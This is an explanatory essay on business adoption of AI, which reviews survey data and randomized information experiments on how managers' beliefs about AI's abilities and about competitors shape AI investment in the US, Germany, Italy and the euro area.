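American firms are often unsure whether they will use AI. The US Census Bureau added questions on AI to its business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 22.2% of US firms did not know whether they would be using AI in six months, slightly more than the 21.6% that planned to. In North Carolina, where answers closely track the national average, firms with no plans to use AI most often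 said that it did not apply to their business. The second most common reason was not knowing what AI could do. These reasons may overlap, because a plumbing firm that has never looked into AI could truthfully give either.

### Small bets or small prices?

Most firms that had not invested in AI expected to start soon. In the CFO Survey, 59% of firms invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026. If all the firms that had invested planned to continue, about two-thirds of the others expected to start within a year.

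Firms have sometimes adopted AI more slowly than they expected. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Forecasts from the end of 2025 were much closer. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

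Firms' spending on AI was modest. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median firm spent $2,000 on AI in 2025. Median planned spending for 2026 was $12,500 among firms with fewer than 500 employees and $300,000 among larger ones. The smaller firms planned to spend more per employee, $357 compared with $258. Both figures are close to the price of a one-year subscription for one person, which was $300 at the accounting practice.

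| Planned AI spending, 2026 | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Building or customising their own systems | 24% | 31% |
| Hardware | 7% | 13% |

This spending fits the waiting model, in which firms buy what they can cancel and put off what they cannot undo, but the low price of AI explains it about as well as uncertainty does. Firms with no doubts about AI's capabilities might spend the same way, since a $30-a-month subscription has to save very little time to pay for itself, and a 40-person company would never build its own AI system.

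The spending is a trial only if the firm uses the results to make a later decision. Tewari cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of small steps is not automatically an option. The firm must have limited its losses and must face a real choice later about whether to go further. A practice that renews its subscriptions every January without checking the error rate has bought a tool, not an option, and in two years it will know little more about the redesign than it does now.

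Most businesses that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey had made no operational changes to support it. Using the same survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of firms using AI had put it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In the CFO Survey, finance chiefs rated their motives for investing from 0 to 4 and gave the highest score, 2.9, to improving production efficiency. That sounds more like buying a useful tool than paying to find out what AI can do, although a firm can do both at once.

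Comparing firms with one another would give stronger evidence than the overall pattern. If uncertainty is affecting how firms invest, the least certain firms should put the largest share of their AI budgets into things they can cancel, just as the less certain manufacturing plants rented more of their equipment. The CFO Survey cannot test this because it records how firms divide their spending but not how certain they are.

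### Trying AI and relying on it

Published adoption rates differ so much, in large part because they define adoption differently, that they could be used to argue either that almost nothing is holding firms back or that almost everything is. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the source of Benaich's figure in the table below, uses payments that businesses made through the software company Ramp and counts a business if it paid for any AI product during the month. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, looking for large listed companies that rely on AI in production.

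| What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any use, seven countries, summer 2026 | 78% |
| Any use, euro area, December 2025 | 70% |
| Spent money on AI in 2025, US CFO Survey | 59% |
| Paid for AI in September 2026, US firms using Ramp | 56% |
| Used AI in a business function in the past two weeks, US Census, winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| AI in production or deeply integrated, S&P 500, 2025 | 21% |
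| Significant use, euro area, December 2025 | 7% |

The Census figure of 18% is far below the 78% of American firms in the Atlanta Fed's panel that used AI. The surveys weight large firms differently, but this explains less than a quarter of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census rate rises only to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The wording of the survey question also affects the measured adoption rate. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and the last reading was 10%. It then asked about use in "any business function", and the rate rose to about 18% within two months. The two groups of respondents may also differ in ways that weighting cannot correct, since only about one in ten of the businesses the bureau approached replied.

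Surveys disagree about how many firms use AI lightly, but far fewer firms use it heavily. In the euro area, 70% of firms use AI and 7% use it significantly. Large firms are more likely than tiny ones to use AI at all (87% against 60%), but Ferrando and colleagues found that the share of significant users is about the same at every firm size. If uncertainty about capabilities matters, under the waiting model it would limit heavy use, because a firm can try AI for the price of a few subscriptions but must reorganize work in ways that are hard to reverse before it can rely on AI.

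About 60% of S&P 500 companies were exploring or piloting AI in 2025, judging by their annual reports. Yu and colleagues extracted the passages about AI from each company's reports and had a language model score them from 1, for no sign of adoption, to 5, for AI at the core of the business. Best Buy scored 2 for training its staff in AI to help customers, and FedEx scored 4 for using AI to run its operations more efficiently. In 2025, 18% of companies scored 1 and 21% scored 4 or 5. Among banks, 85% were at the pilot stage and none had reached a 5. Banks are strictly regulated, so their caution may not come from doubts about what AI can do.

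### A dip before the gains

Piloting AI may itself be costly. Yu and colleagues compared companies outside the technology sector with themselves in earlier years, adjusting for effects common to all companies in a given year. A company's net profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower at the pilot stage than when it had no AI, and 12.6 points higher at the deepest stage of adoption. Economists call this pattern a J-curve and usually explain it by saying that firms pay for data systems, integration and disrupted work before they see any benefit.

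The average company in the study kept 12 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, so a dip of 2.7 cents is more than a fifth of its profit. If AI causes the dip, a firm that moves beyond subscriptions would pay for consultants and also give up some profit for an unknown time. It could not recover that profit if the later gains never came, so an uncertain firm would have a stronger reason to keep its spending small.

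The evidence that AI causes the dip is weak. When Yu and colleagues compared companies with others in the same sector and year, the dip shrank to 1.7 points, which could be chance. Technology companies showed no dip. Slipping profits may also lead companies to start exploring AI to cut costs. Yu and colleagues treat all these results as correlations.

The evidence for the later gain is no stronger. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector were at the deepest stage, and they were probably the ones likely to benefit most, so finance chiefs at other companies have little reason to expect a 12.6-point gain. The study also found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, which executives in the central-bank surveys expect to rise.

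### A few firms spend most of the money

Firms that don't adopt AI lower the adoption rate but have very little effect on total AI spending. In the summer 2026 survey, American firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 billion in total, and 2% of firms accounted for more than half of all AI spending.

Few firms are near that average. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, surveyed the Atlanta Fed's panel in March and found a similar mean of $2,068 per employee, up from $1,358 in 2025. Yet more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. The researchers capped the answers of the top 1%, which lowered the mean by a third, from $3,108.

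According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the median among the top 1% of US businesses was $7,400 per employee in July, more than 600 times what the typical company spent. The typical company therefore spent about $12 per employee that month, or under $150 a year at that rate, which agrees well with the Atlanta Fed's answers.

If the 14% of firms in the CFO Survey that blamed a lack of knowledge for not investing in AI had each spent $12,500, the median for small firms, average AI spending would have risen by only about $1,700 per firm. That is about 0.02% of the $8.3 million average planned for 2026, which a handful of very large firms dominate.

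Uncertainty could therefore noticeably reduce total investment only if it restrained the biggest spenders. The survey did not ask firms that had invested what kept them from investing more. Uncertainty could be restraining the biggest spenders even though their spending is rising fast, since a company that doubles its AI budget might have tripled it if it had been sure what next year's models could do.

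### Not knowing and not buying

Finance chiefs who say they held back on AI because they did not know what it could do may be wrong about the reason, even if they really did not know. Executives asked why their firm has bought no AI will usually find an answer, even if nobody ever raised the subject at a meeting. Their ignorance may also be a result of not buying. An accounting firm learns whether AI can reconcile its clients' books largely by trying it on them, so a firm that has spent nothing on AI will tend to know little about what it can do, whatever kept it from spending.

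Firms that are unsure about AI may also have other reasons not to use it. Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms and firms with older directors were less likely to use AI. If these firms are also less sure what AI can do, researchers who compare sure and unsure firms would mistake the effects of habits, old software or a lack of profitable uses for the effect of uncertainty. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers can give randomly chosen firms accurate information about AI's abilities and see whether they then invest more than firms that didn't receive it.

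## What happens when managers are shown what AI can do?

In an information experiment, researchers ask managers what they believe, show a fact to some of them, ask all of them again, and then track what their firms do. A manager's first answer is the *prior* and the second is the *posterior*. Because the managers who see the fact are chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Suppose 1,000 accounting practices think, on average, that AI could do 40% of a bookkeeper's work. Researchers show half of them an expert estimate of 70%. Those practices then answer 52% on average, while the others stay at 40%. A year later, 30% of the practices that saw the estimate use AI, compared with 24% of the rest. The practices that saw it moved 12 points toward a figure 30 points away, so they gave it a weight $w$ of 0.4:

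$$\text{posterior} = \text{prior} + w\,(\text{signal} - \text{prior}).$$

Economists call $w$ the learning rate. It is low when managers trust their own view or distrust the source. Researchers find the effect of belief on behaviour by dividing the difference in behaviour by the difference in belief. Here that is 6 divided by 12, so each extra point of belief raises the share of practices using AI by half a point.

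Researchers need to know what managers believed beforehand because the same fact can push managers' estimates in opposite directions. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* predicts that managers who underestimated the share of AI adopters will raise their estimates, those who overestimated it will lower theirs, and those who guessed right will keep theirs. If as many managers guessed too high as too low, the average estimate might not move, even though most of them had learned something.

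The division gives the wrong answer if the message changes behaviour in some other way. For example, it might remind a partner to call back a software salesman. Managers may also give the answers they think the researchers want, although that matters less if the researchers check a year later. If a message changes both a firm's expectation and its uncertainty, researchers cannot tell which one changed its behaviour. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in New Zealand by using several messages.

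### German firms in June 2024

Manuel Menkhoff, then an economist at the ifo Institute, a German research centre, ran the experiment that best shows whether beliefs about AI change what firms do. In *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), he registered a plan to randomly divide about 6,000 German firms into three groups between 3 and 26 June 2024. One group would read about recent studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI. Another would learn how common AI had been in its own industry a year earlier. The third would see neither.

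Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, finds that information about what AI can do raised firms' beliefs about its productivity potential, whether they were initially hopeful or sceptical, but did not reduce their uncertainty. A year later, firms that had received the information were more likely to use AI, provided that the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

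The firms did not become more certain, so lower uncertainty probably doesn't explain the extra adoption. More likely, they came to expect more from AI. Low expectations were therefore holding back at least some German firms in 2024. This is better evidence that knowledge matters than the survey answers American finance chiefs chose to explain why they had not invested, because Menkhoff changed what firms knew and then observed what they did.

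A survey reaches one person per firm, so that person's authority matters. An owner who becomes more hopeful about AI can buy it the same week, while a finance director may fail to persuade the board. The effect appeared among respondents who make the decisions, as it should if beliefs drive adoption. But Menkhoff could not assign authority at random, and respondents with more of it probably run smaller firms, which may buy software more quickly for other reasons.

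The extra adoption may also have come from firms that would have adopted AI a few months later anyway. According to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 27% of German companies used AI in July 2024, up from 13.3% a year before, and another 17.5% planned to use it in the coming months. Many firms that saw no information must therefore have started using AI before Menkhoff's follow-up.

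Because of the doubling, the industry figures were also out of date by the time firms read them. If they came from the same survey as the 13.3%, a typical firm saw a figure about half the current one. Firms still became more optimistic about AI.

Firms became more optimistic about AI's potential, which is different from forecasting their own financial results. The ifo Institute's head of surveys said in the same release that companies expected AI to raise their productivity by more than 10%. Eighteen months later, the German executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise their sales per employee by 0.87% over three years. German firms may have become less optimistic in between, but more of the gap probably comes from the difference in questions, one about productivity and the other about sales.

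Information about the industry also had its own effects. After learning about adoption among their competitors, firms that already used AI cut their prices, and firms that did not yet use it became more optimistic about their business. Neither reaction requires a change in beliefs about what AI can do. For example, a firm may cut prices because it now knows that its rivals have the same tool. Attributing all of the informed firms' later behaviour to their beliefs about productivity would therefore overstate the effect of those beliefs.

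### More hopeful but no surer

In the simplest theory of learning, evidence that changes a firm's expectation also makes the firm surer. If the belief and the evidence both follow bell curves, a firm that moves a share $w$ of the way toward the evidence also cuts its variance by the share $w$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{posterior}} = (1-w)\,\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}.$$

Suppose a firm expects a 2% gain, with a standard deviation of 2 points. It then reads a study that found a 10% gain and moves its estimate a quarter of the way, to 4%. Its standard deviation should fall to about 1.7 points. Noise in survey answers could easily hide a fall that small, so the firms in Menkhoff's study may have become slightly more certain without it being detectable.

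But firms can also rationally become less sure as they learn more. Suppose an executive thinks AI will either transform the firm and raise productivity by 10% or do nothing. At a 20% chance of transformation, the expected gain is 2% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. If the studies persuade the executive that the chance is 40%, the expected gain doubles to 4%, but the standard deviation rises to 4.9 points. If the executive's estimate kept rising, it would have to pass 80% before the executive was surer than at the start.

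A firm may also believe the studies but not know whether they apply to it. As in Tewari's model, the gain depends partly on the firm's own ability to use AI, and the firm can learn only about the technology from a study of other workplaces. For example, a firm might think it is equally likely to capture a quarter or three-quarters of what the best users gain. If it believes the best users gain 4%, it expects to gain 2%, give or take 1 point. If a study then convinces it that they gain 8%, its expectation and its uncertainty both double, to 4%, give or take 2 points.

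This seems the most natural reading of the German result, because studies of AI at the time covered fairly specific jobs. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) cites research in which generative AI made customer service agents 14% more productive, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A toolmaker who reads that finding learns that AI helps some workers, but not how well it would help in a factory. If the number is a surprise, the toolmaker may also become less confident than before, since people who find they guessed badly have reason to trust their next guess less.

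The New Zealand managers, in contrast, became much more certain after hearing professional forecasts of their country's economic growth, which is the same number for every firm. No forecaster can give a German toolmaker an equivalent number for AI, because the number will differ from firm to firm.

A higher expected payoff may not be enough to justify a decision that is hard to undo. Suppose information raises the chance of the good case from 50% to 70% for the redesign that costs 100 and pays either 180 or 40. Acting now is then worth 38 instead of 10, but waiting a year is worth 51 instead of 36. The firm should still wait, and keep waiting until it is about 89% sure of the good case. It doesn't need to be that sure to buy a subscription. Information that makes firms more optimistic but no more certain should therefore increase subscriptions much more than redesigns, and a yes-or-no question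 about using AI would not distinguish the two.

### What tax advisers learned about their clerks

Brüll and colleagues tested a more specific belief, about how much of a job machines could already do. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed Germany's licensed tax advisers, using the official register and more than 80,000 email addresses, and got 1,736 usable responses. The median firm had nine employees and did work similar to that of the accounting practice in the earlier examples, though that practice is much larger.

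Respondents estimated what percentage of the core work in four occupations computers could do as of 2024. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups saw a short animated chart comparing their own answers with official expert figures. One of these groups saw the comparison for the two junior occupations, another for the two senior ones and the third for all four. Respondents in the fourth group saw only their own answers. Everyone then estimated again, with no way to go back and copy their earlier answers.

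The expert figures come from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, which lists the core tasks in about 4,000 occupations and calculates the share that a computer could do alone with existing technology.

| Occupation | Expert figure | Respondents who guessed lower | Average shift after seeing all four figures | Resulting change in expected growth of revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
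| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | +13.1 points | +7.3 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | +12.2 points | +5.8 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | +9.1 points | +3.6 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | +9.3 points | +4.1 points |

The 99.3% of respondents who guessed lower than the experts were not necessarily wrong. The experts' answer was 100%, so anyone who doubted that a computer could do a clerk's entire job guessed lower. The experts reached 100% because accounting software has long handled bookkeeping, payroll and VAT returns, and they counted every task equally without considering how often the software needs help. Even the best AI model in the 2026 month-end test met little more than half of the grading criteria. An adviser who answered 60% for clerks may have had a fair idea of what it is like to rely on the software.

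The advisers moved their estimates toward the experts', most of all for junior jobs. They also changed their estimates for jobs they had not been shown. Those who saw figures only for advisers and auditors raised their estimates for clerks, and those who saw figures only for clerks raised theirs for advisers and auditors.

Respondents learned least about their own work. When estimating for clerks and assistants, those who started further from the expert figure revised by more, as expected if they took the figure seriously. For tax advisers, who made up 98% of the sample, there was no clear link between the initial gap and the size of the revision. Respondents raised their estimates for tax advisers by 9 points on average, but that looks more like a general impression that automation had gone further than they thought. Advisers may know their own job too well to defer to a government table,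 or they may not want to accept that software could do most of it.

Brüll and colleagues used the random charts to work out what the new beliefs did to firms' plans. At the average change in belief, expected revenue growth rose by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6 points, from about 12% and 10%. Expected wage growth rose by only 0.3 points. Plans to hire and to dismiss staff did not change by a statistically significant amount. (The researchers calculated these effects at the average shift in belief. The more usual yardstick, one standard deviation of belief, would have given figures about twice as large.)

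The German market for tax advice explains much of why managers planned to hire just as many clerks after deciding that a computer could do more of the clerks' work. There were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so a firm that put off hiring could not count on finding anyone later. In the waiting model, a firm should hire at once if leaving the job empty costs enough, as it clearly might here. The government also fixes fees for many standard services, so clients cannot easily make faster advisers charge less, as KPMG did with its auditor, and advisers can use the time they save to take on more clients.

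Firms this small also have trouble saving enough time to eliminate a job. If a clerk's tasks all take equally long, 13 percentage points is about five hours of a 40-hour week. A firm with two clerks would save about ten hours a week, which is useful in tax season but far less than one full-time job.

Some clients will still want to deal with a person. When asked why they hire clerks whose tasks software could do, respondents often said that tax advice is a people business. They described clients who keep a year's receipts in a shoebox and hand over the whole box for somebody to sort.

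The new beliefs had more effect on what firms wanted their staff to learn. The share planning further training rose by about 5 percentage points from 76%, and respondents were more likely to think that writing instructions for AI (up 4.8 points) and working with legal software (up 3.9 points) would become relevant to the job. Firms where the respondent already used AI regularly did change their staffing plans, with somewhat less hiring and fewer dismissals. Perhaps only people who have used the technology know how to act on the information, but regular use was not randomly assigned, and regular users differ from other advisers in many ways.

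### A two-minute video about lost jobs

In both German experiments, good news about AI's abilities made firms keener to use it. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, found that evidence of AI displacing workers, which also shows its abilities, can put managers off. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them one of three videos lasting about two minutes. One summarised studies of AI's productivity benefits, another summarised the evidence of displacement, and the third, for the control group, gave plain facts about AI companies.

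The managers who watched the video about jobs became much less willing to adopt AI in their teams or to argue for it. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which left about two in three of them below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. Their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, which left 58% of them below the control average.

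The video about productivity made no significant difference on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. It did make managers more eager to argue for AI if their teams used it little, they had less say over technology or their executives were less supportive.

The comparison with Germany suggests that good news about AI has less effect on managers in 2026, when most will already have heard that it saves time. In mid-2024, only 27% of German companies used AI. By late 2025, about three-quarters of the American and British managers said their teams used it at least weekly, and over 70% already felt positive about it. The managers in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a German hiring experiment, were equally familiar with AI, since 67% of them used it daily or several times a week.

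The prospect of job losses was newer information to the managers. Before the videos, 13% of them expected AI mainly to displace labour, and more than half expected it to help workers do more. Seeing evidence that AI can do people's jobs led them to see fewer benefits and more risks in it, and the two changes account for about equal parts of their reluctance. A manager who thought only of the firm's costs might have become keener on AI, because the same evidence shows that it is capable. But middle managers have teams to look after, and their standing often depends on the size of those teams, so what is good for the firm may not appeal to them. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance*, have registered a related experiment in which they plan to tell managers how many workers in their sector accept AI before asking about adoption.

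The fall in staffing intentions is harder to explain, and the beliefs the researchers measured do not account for it. Managers scaled back their plans for both staff and AI, and those who had been expecting to hire scaled back most. A wish to protect staff might have led them to want more people, and a wish to replace staff would have led them to want more AI. Merritt and colleagues think the managers were trying to keep things as they were. Greater uncertainty would produce a similar pattern, except that the waiting model predicts firms would try out more AI while putting off hiring. The researchers did not ask managers how unsure they were, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

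The sample also calls for some caution. Prolific's members are more comfortable with technology than most people, and because they are paid, some may pretend to be managers. The researchers recruited only members who had told the site that they supervised others, but 88 of the 2,100 people who opened the survey said at the start that they did not, and the researchers turned them away.

Merritt and colleagues also found what looks like the opposite of Menkhoff's result on authority. In Germany, information led to adoption where the respondent had the power to decide. In the United States and Britain, the productivity video worked best on managers with less authority over technology. The results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Menkhoff's study counted adoption by the firm, which requires someone with a budget. Merritt and colleagues counted managers speaking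 up for AI, which any manager can do. The video worked best on managers with less authority because those who have had the least to do with AI have the most to learn.

### Plans and actions

Merritt and colleagues recorded intentions within minutes of the video, on scales from 1 to 5. A manager who has just watched two minutes of bad news about AI and jobs is likely to answer less favorably than they would at the next budget meeting. The results show the direction in which the evidence shifts managers' intentions, but they are a poor guide to how much AI the managers' firms will buy.

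Among tax advisers, the new beliefs raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI by 9.4 points, from about 71%. Brüll and colleagues also offered respondents who had not heard of AI tools for tax work a link to a page about them. The new beliefs raised the share who clicked by only 2.4 points, from about 81%. The high starting rate left less room for an increase, but that explains only part of the difference. The new beliefs persuaded about a third of the firms that would otherwise have had no plans to adopt, but only about an eighth of the people who would otherwise not have clicked. Clicking a link is also much easier than adopting AI.

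To measure the effect on hiring, the researchers matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements. Between April and August 2025, the new beliefs raised the share of firms advertising a job by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brüll and colleagues say their margin of error, from −0.19 to +0.50 points, excludes even moderate effects. But only 1.3% of firms advertised a job, so that range runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of nearly 40%. The data rule out a collapse in hiring but not a modest change, and four months is a short time to look for effects of beliefs on three-year plans.

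Menkhoff's follow-up is stronger evidence because it came a year later and firms were reporting what they had done. Brüll and colleagues add that, in Menkhoff's data, firms in services, manufacturing and retail eventually carry out their stated plans to adopt AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that American firms have also recently predicted their own AI use fairly accurately.

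That is more reassuring about the plans firms make on their own than about plans they announce just after a researcher has shown them a chart. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* plans to ask some of its firms again after 12 months whether they use AI. It may also be possible to match the firms to official employment records, which would show any change in staffing regardless of what managers had said they would do.

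## How do beliefs about competitors change AI investment?

Suppose the partners of the accounting practice hear that a similar firm across town has redesigned its month-end work around AI. That firm may have run trials and liked the results, so its decision is a hint about what AI is worth. The competitor may also use AI to win the partners' clients, which would make waiting more expensive.

A competitor's investment can give a firm two separate reasons to invest. It can be evidence that AI works, and it can mean that the firm will lose business by waiting. In the earlier example, a redesign costs 100 and pays either 180 or 40, with equal odds. If a firm like the one across town would invest 60% of the time when AI is good at the work and 30% of the time when it is not, seeing that firm invest raises the partners' chance of the good outcome from 50% to 67%. If the other firm's owner buys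 every new gadget, the partners learn nothing about AI from the investment. But if they start a year late, that firm will take 40 of the 180 they could have earned.

| | Acting now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10 | 36 |
| The news is a hint about AI | 33 | 48 |
| The news is a threat to clients | 10 | 18 |

The hint makes the partners more hopeful about AI and raises the value of both investing now and waiting. The threat doesn't change their opinion of AI, but it lowers the value of waiting. In both cases they should still wait, but by a much smaller margin, and more news of either kind could lead them to invest. An outsider would see one firm copying another and could not tell whether the hint or the threat was the reason.

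The threat to clients is an example of strategic complementarity, in which competitors' investment makes a firm's own more worthwhile. Tewari allows for rivals by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting, and leaves the way firms react to one another for later work. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, do model those reactions. With only one country, each firm in their model invests

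$$k = (1-\lambda)\,E[\omega] + \lambda\,E[K],$$

where $\omega$ is what the technology is worth, $K$ is the average investment of other firms, $E$ marks the firm's best guess, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much it gains from keeping up. Rivalry works through the second term. Learning works through the first, because a firm that sees others investing heavily raises its guess of $\omega$. If $\lambda$ were 0.4 and each extra point of $K$ raised the guess by 0.28 points, the firm would invest $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.28 \approx 0.57$ points more. An experiment that changes what firms believe about their competitors measures that total, and the same total could come from many different mixtures of learning and rivalry.

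### Italian plans for robots and AI

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in the Bank of Italy's annual business survey, run in spring 2025. About 3,000 firms with at least 20 employees estimated what share of similar companies were using robots or AI. The researchers then told a random half of them the share among firms of their sector and size in the previous year's survey. Finally, all the firms forecast their competitors' adoption in 2027 and described their own plans.

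Among firms that did not see the figure, 93% had guessed too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below it. This comparison slightly overstates their error, because they estimated current use while the figure also counted firms that had only planned to adopt by the end of 2024. But they did underestimate adoption. They expected 19% of their competitors to use either technology by 2027, even though about 28% of the firms in the survey already used AI.

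Seeing the figure raised that forecast to 27%. It also changed firms' own plans, though only for robots.

| Plans to use by 2027 | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure | Effect of each extra point of expected competitor adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | +0.70 points |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | +0.02 points |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | +0.07 points |

Neither AI result differs significantly from zero, but the margins of error reach about 0.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show that firms ignore their competitors' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans were already common, which left less room for an increase, but about half of the firms had no such plans. Most Italian firms that used AI were experimenting with it, whereas most robot users relied on their robots. The more convincing suggestion is that a competitor's use of AI was therefore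 less alarming than its use of robots.

The wording may also have mattered. The figure combined robots and AI, so no firm learned how many of its competitors used AI. A machine-tool maker that heard that half of similar firms used one or the other would probably think of robots.

Cullen and colleagues compared markets to separate learning from rivalry. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to fear, so if rivalry drives firms' response, the response should be weaker in markets that a few firms dominate. For robots, it was slightly stronger in those markets (0.73 points against 0.57), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that learning must play some part. This is weak evidence, because firms in a concentrated market still have rivals and may watch each other more closely than firms in a market with many competitors.

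### Twelve countries in late 2025

Baumann and colleagues asked only about AI. They ran their experiment in the European Central Bank's business survey between 19 November and 15 December 2025, and 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries answered all the key questions. Most interviews were by telephone, which avoided a problem in Italy, where most respondents could go back and correct their first guess after seeing the answer, and some apparently did.

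In *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy together. A random half then learned the actual shares. On average, the guesses were 14 percentage points too low for the firm's own country and 7 points too low for the three large countries. The summary of the European Central Bank's edition of the paper gives an average gap of more than 20 points, mostly from guesses that were too low. These figures can all be right if the largest one averages the size of the errors regardless of direction, while in the smaller ones overestimates cancel some of the underestimates.

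When Ferrando and colleagues weighted the same answers to represent the whole economy, the average underestimate was 25 points among large firms and 14 among the rest. It was only about 5 points in information technology and research, where firms probably hear more about what others are doing.

Firms that heard no figures expected 24% of similar domestic firms to invest in AI over the next year, but about three-quarters of those making the estimate planned to put some of their own investment into AI. (Ferrando and colleagues report that only 22% of small and medium-sized firms planned to invest. That is hard to reconcile with the average firm planning to put 8% of its investment into AI, since very few planned to put in more than a third.) Many firms may count their own AI subscriptions as investment but picture something bigger when they think about competitors.

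Hearing the actual shares of competitors investing in AI raised firms' forecasts for domestic competitors from 23.6% to 27.9%. It also raised the share of their own investment that firms planned to spend on AI from 8.3% to 10.1%. Baumann and colleagues then separated the effects of beliefs about domestic and foreign competitors. Each additional percentage point in the expected share of domestic competitors investing raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

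The 0.57 estimate depends partly on the estimate for foreign beliefs, which was −0.22 and could be due to chance. Together, the two effects account for the average change in plans ($0.57 \times 4.3 - 0.22 \times 3.3 \approx 1.7$). If foreign beliefs have no effect, the estimated response to domestic beliefs falls to about 0.42, which is the 1.8-point rise in plans divided by the 4.3-point rise in domestic beliefs.

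Learning and rivalry could both explain why only domestic competitors matter. A Portuguese accountant does not lose clients to a French one, and learns little from one who works under different tax rules. Baumann and colleagues also compared groups of firms, and the pattern favoured rivalry. The response was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, the reverse of the Italian result for robots. It was also larger among firms with low sales. But in both groups with large responses, the information's effect on beliefs was too imprecise for those estimates to be reliable. Neither experiment asked firms what they thought AI was worth after hearing the figures, which would be the most direct test.

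### When every firm responds to every other

If firms respond to one another, a small push can have a large effect. Suppose a tax credit raises AI investment in an industry by one point. Competitors notice and add 0.57 points, then respond to each other's increase with another $0.57^2 \approx 0.32$, and so on. The total is

$$1 + 0.57 + 0.57^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.57} \approx 2.3.$$

More than half of the final increase would come from firms reacting to one another.

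However, this sum works only if firms' beliefs and responses concern the same quantity, and in the experiment they did not. The belief was about the share of firms that would invest in AI, while the response was the share of its own budget that a firm would spend on it. If a practice raises AI from 8% to 9% of its investment, the number of firms investing stays the same, so competitors who look only at that number see no change.

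Calculating the chain reaction properly requires the effect on whether a firm invests at all. Baumann and colleagues estimate this effect at 0.54, almost the same as the previous figure, but the 95% margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.3. At the low end there would be no chain reaction, while at a response of 1 or more each round would be at least as large as the last and the total would have no limit. The multiplier of 2.3 is therefore an illustration, since it depends heavily on the response used to calculate it.

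| Response to one extra point | Where it comes from | Total effect of a one-point push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Response to each point by which a firm had guessed too low | 1.2 |
| 0.24 | Low end of the margin of error | 1.3 |
| 0.42 | Average change in plans divided by average change in beliefs | 1.7 |
| 0.57 | Main estimate | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | High end of the margin of error | about 10 |

The first row is probably the best guide to the first year or so. Firms do not see their competitors' budgets, and when the researchers gave them the actual shares, they moved their guesses only about a third of the way toward those figures. The chain would therefore start slowly and approach the larger totals only as firms gradually learned what others had done.

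The total also depends on why firms respond. A rival that takes clients does the same damage whether it bought AI because it believed in AI's value or because it copied another firm, so rivalry prompts further investment in every round. But a copied decision provides no new evidence about AI. Firms that knew about the tax credit would learn nothing about AI's worth from the extra investment, so only rivalry would lead them to invest more. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.7.

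In the European Central Bank's edition, Baumann and colleagues conclude that gaps between countries are likely to reinforce themselves because firms respond mainly to domestic competitors. Under the assumptions behind the multiplier of 2.3, a 10-point gap caused by local conditions alone would widen to about 23 points and then stop growing. Likewise, if several well-known firms abandoned AI projects, others would cut back too.

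### Good information or a shared mistake

In both experiments, the researchers corrected firms' mistaken beliefs about their competitors. But knowing how many competitors have invested helps a firm judge AI only if those competitors had good reasons to invest. Many of them may not know yet whether their investment has paid off.

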